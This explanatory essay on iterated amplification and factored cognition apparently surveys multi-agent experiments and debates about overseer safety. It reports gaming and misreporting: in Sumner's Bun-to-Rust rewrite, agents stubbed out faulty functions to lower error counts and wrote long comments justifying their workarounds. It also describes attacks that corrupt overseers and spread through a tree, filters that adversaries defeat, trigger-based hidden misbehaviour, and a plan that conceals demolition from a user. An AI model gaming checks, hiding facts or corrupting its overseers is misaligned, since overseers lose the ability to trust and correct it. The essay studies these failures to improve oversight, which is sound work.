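The last rule removes agents that have become confused. Roughly one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than 700 tokens. The errors in long replies also tended to recur at particular steps, where wrong answers could have won the vote. One step still took 18 rounds of voting, but the system made every move correctly.

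Voting required small steps, because agents that each made 10,000 moves would almost never agree on a correct sequence. When each agent makes one move and a move is accepted once it leads by three votes, the whole task should succeed about 99.9% of the time, provided the errors are independent.

However, nobody had to work out how to split the task. A standard strategy for 20 disks can be explained in two sentences. On every other move, the smallest disk moves one peg to the right, going from the third peg back to the first. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Each piece is one move, and an agent can choose it without knowing anything else about the game. In the exercise about groups, the equivalent of one move is checking a line of the finished proof, but the difficult part was thinking of the elements that commute with *a*.

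Models can often suggest a suitable strategy for this puzzle themselves, but the puzzle is famous and its solution is published. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish having an insight from executing a plan, and say that they tested execution. In preliminary experiments, they let agents propose ways to split the multiplication of large numbers, while other agents voted on the proposals. The results were promising, but multiplication has a well-known method too. They leave open whether some important problems are ones that nobody can split like this, or for which finding the split would take too much computation.

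### A model that calls itself

The method in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) leaves more of the splitting to the model. As *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes it, a long document stays outside the model, which opens parts of the document with a program. The model records what it finds, calls itself on subquestions and adds their answers to its notes.

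To find how many of 2,000 archived letters mention a debt, the model could look at a few pages to see how the letters are arranged, write code to separate them, call a copy of itself on each letter and count the yes answers. This is much like working with Ought's pointers.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a version in which each copy has its own "frame" and can read only that frame while it runs. A copy can solve its subproblem directly or call further copies, but it returns only its answer to the copy that called it. This arrangement is close to HCH, with a model in Hugh's place. It also has the drawback Harth described, because anything else the copy learned is lost.

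On OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about long texts, the method still performed well at a million tokens (about 750,000 words), while models that read everything in one pass did much worse. This is better evidence for IDA than the Towers of Hanoi result, because the model had to decide what to open and what to ask.

But the difficulty was again length. Models that read the whole text did worse because they had to attend to too much at once, and a copy that receives a short extract can usually understand it. The computer science graduates with the algebra textbook, however, didn't understand their exercise even though it was only one line long.

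### When several agents do worse than one

A team of agents normally uses more computing than a single agent, so it may do better for that reason alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) controls for this by giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and amount of computing. It covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents in a team worked separately, had a central coordinator, coordinated among themselves, or used a mixture of these arrangements.

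How well teams did depended on whether their way of coordinating suited the structure of the task. Teams are most likely to help when the parts of a task hardly affect each other. In comparing the accounts of ten companies, for example, each agent can read one company's accounts and send back a few figures. Teams are more likely to do badly on a plan in which every step changes what is possible next, because each agent has to use part of its budget to find out what the others did. Stronger models performed better on average in all the arrangements, so switching to a better model may help more than improving the team.

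This matters even for the weak version of factored cognition. If the overseer organises the copies badly, the team may do worse than a single copy, and a model trained on the team's answers would get worse too. She needs a way to tell which tasks to split.

Coordination also takes more computation as teams grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents developed web applications, and teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. Larger teams used more, both per agent and in total. These figures measure only token use, not whether the applications worked. High token use is acceptable in IDA, and its assistants report only to the overseer, which should avoid some of the communication. But it would be risky to assume that 100 assistants are better than eight.

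### One engineer and 64 agents

A software project from 2026 shows how one person can direct many agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025 and makes the Claude models he used, so he is reporting on his employer's product as well as his own.

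He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. After a trial on three files, he had agents translate all 1,448. Over 11 days, he ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. Typically, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers could see the changes but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote them.

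After the translation, error reports largely determined what the agents worked on next. Rust's compiler, which converts the code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors, and the workflow divided them among the agents. Once the program ran, the agents worked through the tests it failed. All the tests eventually passed on six platforms, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the result is in use. In his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, he found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't out yet.

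Sumner chose the overall plan, which was to translate everything at once and stay close to the original. He also spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows. When something went wrong, he usually asked Claude to change the workflow instead of correcting the code himself.

Two of these changes are especially relevant to IDA. Within minutes of starting on all the files, agents that shared a folder began to undo each other's work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced some faulty functions with empty ones, which lowered the error count without finishing the work. IDA is meant to avoid this problem of pursuing an easily measured stand-in for the real goal. The agents also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.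 The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

These episodes support Shah's reply to Wentworth that a team of identical models only has to learn a working method once. One new instruction corrected dozens of agents. But somebody had to notice the problem and know what instruction to write, and Sumner had years of experience with the program.

The finished version had 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. One involved a list that stores file names in blocks. The old code set the block size at 2,048, but an agent wrote 64 as a temporary value and, as good relay players did, left a clear note that a later phase would supply the right one. Nobody acted on the note, so the maximum number of names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

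The project was enormous but a fairly easy case of task decomposition. The old program defined what each part of the new one should do, and more than a million automated checks tested whether it did. The agents also knew both programming languages. In these respects, they were more like the specialists in flash teams than people trying to solve exercises from a textbook they had never read.

### What models can do without a tree

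Leading models now solve many textbook and research-level problems without a tree of people. For the exercise about groups of order *p*², a model can write the whole proof at once, so nobody has to organise 19 helpers. AI became this capable without human overseers splitting the problems, so anyone who doubted that it could was wrong. IDA now has to be justified by its safety, because it isn't needed to reach this level of ability.

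However, these successes are not much evidence for factored cognition. A model that solves an algebra exercise has already learned algebra from a vast amount of text, and the workers in the tree lack that knowledge. When the model reasons at length, it can also refer back to its earlier steps. In this respect it is more like Harth's person who thinks for a century than like a worker who receives one subquestion and leaves. It may still break the problem into parts, but those parts don't have to make sense to anyone else.

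Reppert and colleagues predicted this. In 2023, systems built from visible steps did better on complex tasks because a single call to a model was too weak, but the group expected training on final results to overtake such systems unless people built much better tools for working with them. They worried that this training rewards answers that look good, including answers that are wrong in ways people can't easily detect.

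Even when models can solve a problem, a human may not be able to follow and check their work. An overseer with fifteen minutes and some helpers could check the five-line proof about groups, but a research proof might introduce a dozen new concepts and depend on hundreds of earlier results. Having the proof means she doesn't have to find the key idea, but her helpers still have to understand what each line claims.

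Even when each step is simple, there can be too many for a person to read. One person checking the solution to the Towers of Hanoi at five seconds per move would need about 1,460 hours. Reading the million or so lines that Sumner's agents added to Bun, at ten lines a minute, would take about 1,680 hours, or ten months of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he also relied on tests and on reviewers that were copies of the model that wrote the code. A short program can check every move in the puzzle, and Bun's tests can catch many mistakes that the reviewers miss.

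Nobody has a comparable test for a transit system or an economic policy, so an overseer judging either one would have to rely much more on the reasoning itself. Reppert and colleagues hope that people will always be able to understand in principle how models solve a task, even when machines do almost all the splitting and checking.

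## Why might the overseer have to read less, and what would that cost?

A well-meaning overseer might read something that makes her stop trying to help. *Universality and security amplification* calls any series of messages with this effect an attack. An attack could be a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or an odd input that happens to affect people badly, much as small changes to a picture can fool image-recognition software. An overseer who is allowed to read anything could come across any of these, so Christiano has considered overseers who read very little.

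### How one corrupted overseer could affect the rest

The risk grows with the number of workers. If each worker has a chance *p* of meeting an attack, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* workers meets one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose *p* is one in a million. A tree with 100 assistants per worker and two levels of delegation has 10,101 people, including the overseer at the top, so the chance is about 1%. A third level brings the total to 1,010,101 people and the chance to 64%.

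One corrupted worker in a million matters mainly because she can spread the attack to others. She can put it into her reply, which the person above her reads. If that person is corrupted too, they can send the attack further up and also write it into new subquestions for their own 100 assistants.

This can happen without anyone planning an attack. A model that imitates the overseer well will also imitate how she behaves when something misleads her, and a model trained to win her approval may learn to mislead her.

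One commenter expects the attacks that spread best to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour, and doubts that the strangest attacks would spread far. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes people into passing it on would stop working as soon as somebody copied it slightly wrong. A rumour or a grievance survives careless copying because each person who repeats it restores the part people respond to.

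### How little she could read

A low-bandwidth overseer can read only a small set of permitted inputs, and that set has to cover the replies to her subquestions as well as the original request. She sees anything else only as a pointer.

Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10<sup>8</sup> queries not to contain an attack, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10<sup>30</sup>. He isn't sure where between the two the attacks would begin. In bits, where each bit is one yes-or-no choice, these numbers are

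log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>8</sup>) ≈ 27 and log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>30</sup>) ≈ 100.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* translates this range into more familiar inputs. The right-hand column below recalculates each one:

| Input | Saunders's range | Recalculated range |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 to 24 | 6 to 24, at 4 bits per pixel |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 to 20 | 5 to 21, at 4.7 bits per letter |
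| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7, at 13.3 bits per word |
| Words of typical English | 10 to 38 | 5 to 20, at about 5 bits per word |

The figure for typical English implies about 2.6 bits per word, which looks too low. It would mean that a reader could always narrow the next word down to about six equally likely candidates. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English has 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 bits per letter, if you consider only how common each word is. Saunders may have used the per-letter figure by mistake. Context makes words easier to predict, and a common rough estimate that accounts for it is one bit per letter, which gives the 5 bits per word in the table.

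By that estimate, the 3,750 words that a high-bandwidth overseer can read in fifteen minutes contain about 19,000 bits. Even Ought's limit of 400 characters, or about 70 words, allows 350 bits, well above the level at which Christiano feels unsafe. So the participants in Ought's experiments had far more to read than a low-bandwidth overseer would.

Christiano's lower figure is roughly what people could test. He imagines someone inventing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, which comes to about 200,000 a year. Ten people would produce two million. He suspects that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Ten testers could then cover the equivalent of 10<sup>8</sup> random queries in three weeks to five years. Covering 10<sup>30</sup> would take them 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> years, even on the most optimistic assumption.

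He would be surprised if such a search found an attack that worked on a careful overseer, such as an AI researcher briefed on every known danger. If it did, he thinks people could probably train the overseer to resist it. These are guesses, and nobody seems to have run the search.

### Whether splitting a question makes it safer

A limit on reading only helps if the workers can still handle long requests. Christiano hopes that the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the simplest questions the tree needs. Suppose the simplest attack has 60 bits and the workers can split every request into questions of 25 bits or fewer. If someone sent the tree a 60-bit attack, no worker would read the whole of it, so an attack on the tree would have to be more complex than an attack on one person. If a group made up of such trees is harder still to attack, repeating the process might eventually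 make attacks too difficult for anyone.

"Complex" here means unlikely rather than long. Christiano imagines someone asking him to pick a query at random. If *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that he picks the query *Q*, its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *µ*(*Q*).

A query that he would pick once in 10<sup>8</sup> tries therefore has a complexity of 27 bits. Half the time, he picks by inventing a larger question and then choosing one of its subquestions, so a subquestion that occurs in many different tasks is likely to come up and has low complexity. For example, someone deciding whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, might need to know when it happened.

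If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is sure to be simpler than the original when someone who saw only the subquestion would have less than a one-in-32 chance of guessing the original. This means the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. Christiano says this can't be the right definition of complexity and hopes for a better one.

However, security and competence conflict under his definition. In the example of the flight to a funeral on Friday, the worker who sorts flights by price needs to know about the funeral to avoid giving a stupid answer. But adding it to her question makes the original request easier to guess, which weakens the security argument that her question is simpler.

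Short questions may not be enough for security, because an attacker could hide a harmful program in the request, which the workers would then run one small step at a time. Christiano later accepted that preventing each worker from seeing the whole input can't provide security by itself, although he still found the general approach plausible.

### A table in place of a person

Saunders points out that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer. If she can receive only 10<sup>8</sup> different inputs, researchers can record her response to each one, and the system can look up that response whenever the input occurs. At 30 seconds per input, recording them all would take about 833,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 417 people. With 10<sup>30</sup> inputs, building the table would be impossible in practice.

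Someone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in a fixed table could design a transit system should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could, because the two behave identically. The overseer can notice a problem only if it shows up in the handful of words in front of her, and nothing she read an hour ago affects her answer. These limits are easy to forget if we imagine her as an intelligent person who would notice if something was going wrong.

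The table would still contain human judgement. Its entries could include judgements that would be very hard to write as a program, such as what people think a phrase means or whether one fact makes another more likely. Christiano also calls this person the "impoverished overseer" and describes her as able to respond only to the billion most common queries. Most of her usual intelligence would have to come from the way the system combines her answers, so someone would have to work out how to combine them.

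### Translating a sentence that nobody reads

Christiano gives an example, which came from Wei Dai, of workers who translate French badly because they never see a whole sentence. A bilingual person has learned from thousands of examples but can use that knowledge only by reading the sentence. A high-bandwidth overseer has time to read a whole page, but a low-bandwidth overseer may see only five words.

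In a discussion of the example, someone, probably Wei Dai, said he knew of only one way such workers could match the best translation software. Each would have to act as a "human neuron" and carry out one small step of the software's calculations, which would make their knowledge of the two languages irrelevant.

Christiano replied that they could translate the text into a description of its meaning, and then translate that description into the other language. They practised on a 20-word English sentence about a class of restless children. A worker receives a pointer to the sentence and considers each of the 19 places where it could be split. One split separates "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" from the rest. She asks for the most plausible meanings of each half, and then which pairs of meanings fit together. Workers below her split the halves in the same way until they reach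 single words or familiar phrases. Others check whether a phrase might be an idiom, or look for similar phrases in a large collection of texts.

This plan is reasonable, but it replaces something people do easily with something they find hard. The workers need a precise way to write down meanings, including what a phrase implies. Christiano admitted that they might have to search a very large database to find the sentence's less obvious reading.

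It may also be hard for the model. Software learns translation from pairs of translated sentences, but at the time of the discussion no software could learn linguistics and use it to work out a translation. If IDA has to learn a harder skill in order to learn an ordinary one, it will fall behind systems that learn the ordinary skill directly. Christiano agreed that amplification faces this restriction in general.

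Mistakes would also be hard to trace. Suppose a customer says the tree chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous sentence. When a neural network makes such an error, training adjusts all the connections that contributed to it. In the tree, thousands of workers may have helped estimate how plausible each meaning was. Another participant suggested starting from the corrected answer and asking, at each step down, which reply would have had to be different. A programmer debugging translation software does something similar, but she can check whether any intermediate result makes sense as language. The workers can't, because they no longer read whole sentences.

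### From a cat's ear to a single pixel

Christiano is more optimistic about recognising pictures, which also seems to require seeing the whole image. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One might say that it is a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, for instance that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily.

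He took this as strong evidence that a tree could classify images by working in the opposite direction. Some workers would each look at one pixel, others would use their replies to find edges, and others would decide whether the edges form an ear, without anyone looking at the whole picture.

The game came from Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at OpenAI. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) tested a simpler version with software on handwritten digits. The judge saw only a few pixels, which two debaters with access to the whole image took turns revealing. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater chose the six.

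The improvement is impressive for so little information, but the debaters had seen the whole image and knew which pixels mattered. A tree of low-bandwidth workers would have to find those pixels. The judge had also learned from many examples where each digit tends to have ink. It still relied on that implicit knowledge, so the experiment shows only that a judge with such knowledge can do well with a small input.

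Another objection is that debaters can argue only about differences they can describe. Most people can tell two similar-looking friends apart in photographs but can't say how they differ. A debater who says "That is Anna because her eyes are further apart" might be wrong about her eyes even if the photograph shows Anna. An honest debater would recognise her but still have no simpler claim to offer as evidence. A cat's ears are an easier case because people already have words for them.

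### Good intentions in small pieces

The knowledge a low-bandwidth overseer loses may include how to be helpful. *Universality and security amplification* gives an example in which workers cause harm even though all their questions sound sensible. One worker asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which action is best according to those values.

Suppose the user wants a transit system, and the description mentions cost and travel times but not the neighbourhoods that construction would destroy. The best answer to the second question is then whatever plan scores highest on that description. That plan might even include keeping quiet about the demolition, because the user would stop the project if he found out, though nobody in the tree wanted to deceive him.

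Christiano suggests asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values. This wording reminds the worker that the guess may be wrong and that checking with the user may be wise. But somebody has to notice the difference between two very similar questions, and Christiano says "being sensible" isn't enough. He expects it to go well mainly because he thinks researchers will develop a better theory of which questions cause trouble.

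Saunders thinks that with a low-bandwidth overseer, people must first work out explicitly how to reason and then have the AI learn the result, whereas with a high-bandwidth overseer the AI can learn from people how to reason. People would have to know in advance how to divide tasks safely and how to approach the philosophical questions that a high-bandwidth overseer could at least partly leave until they came up. Saunders became more nervous about IDA once he concluded that Christiano had the low-bandwidth version in mind.

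### What high-bandwidth results would tell us

Saunders argues that if high-bandwidth oversight fails, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too. An overseer who may read anything can also use any way of splitting a task that works for a low-bandwidth overseer. For example, if people with a whole day and no reading limit can't break a textbook exercise into parts, people who see five words at a time can't either.

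This applies to competence only. The high-bandwidth version could fail because somebody reads an attack, while the low-bandwidth version avoids it.

Success with high bandwidth would be more ambiguous. Saunders hopes that researchers could keep splitting each fifteen-minute piece until the parts were small enough, but he says only that this might work. It might fail for translation, for example. A worker can translate one sentence in fifteen minutes because they can read the whole sentence, but the difficulties with meanings and idioms begin when someone tries to split it further.

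Saunders also thinks the high-bandwidth version could serve as a temporary measure, for limited tasks and a limited time, if researchers have nothing better when they need it. They would have to know how far they could scale it before it failed. In the example with a one-in-a-million risk, two levels of delegation might be acceptable, but three would not.

### Letting her read and checking the messages

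In a 2019 discussion, Wei Dai asked how a low-bandwidth overseer would fit into a proposed safety check. Someone, almost certainly Hubinger, replied that such an overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive. He added that it would be nice if it worked, but he preferred to handle strange inputs with "something like filtered-HCH".

A filter would remove dangerous messages before a worker reads them, so she could read everything else at normal length. The translator could again read her whole sentence. In the example with three levels, a filter that stopped 99% of attacks would lower each worker's risk to one in 100 million and the whole tree's risk from 64% to 1%.

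But the filter has to recognise an attack without falling for it. A person who checks messages is exposed to them, and a model that learned from her may share her weaknesses. The 1% that gets through could also be the most persuasive attacks, since an adversary would keep trying until one passed. The calculation assumes that attacks arrive by chance, so it doesn't apply to such an adversary.

Another option is to accept that the overseer has weaknesses and test the trained model for bad behaviour. Saunders reports that Christiano thought this might make high-bandwidth IDA secure. Hubinger has developed one version, in which the overseer and her assistants look for a description of a situation where the model would behave unacceptably, and training then penalises the model. They look for a description because some situations are impossible to create in a test. For instance, a model might misbehave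 only when it is given the prime factors of a certain 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The testers can't supply the factors, but they might discover that the factors would trigger the misbehaviour. To do this, they would need much better tools for understanding what happens inside a model.

Hubinger also expected the human to drop out of IDA fairly early, once the model had learned how to split tasks. The overseer would then be a model that consults copies of itself. The messages that could corrupt this model might be quite different from those that corrupt a person, so a set of inputs that was safe for the human might not be safe for the model.

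Wei Dai asked whether Christiano agreed that low bandwidth was uncompetitive. As far as Dai remembered, Christiano had last been evenly divided between the two kinds of overseer. A year earlier, Saunders had inferred that Christiano was more committed to low bandwidth than that.
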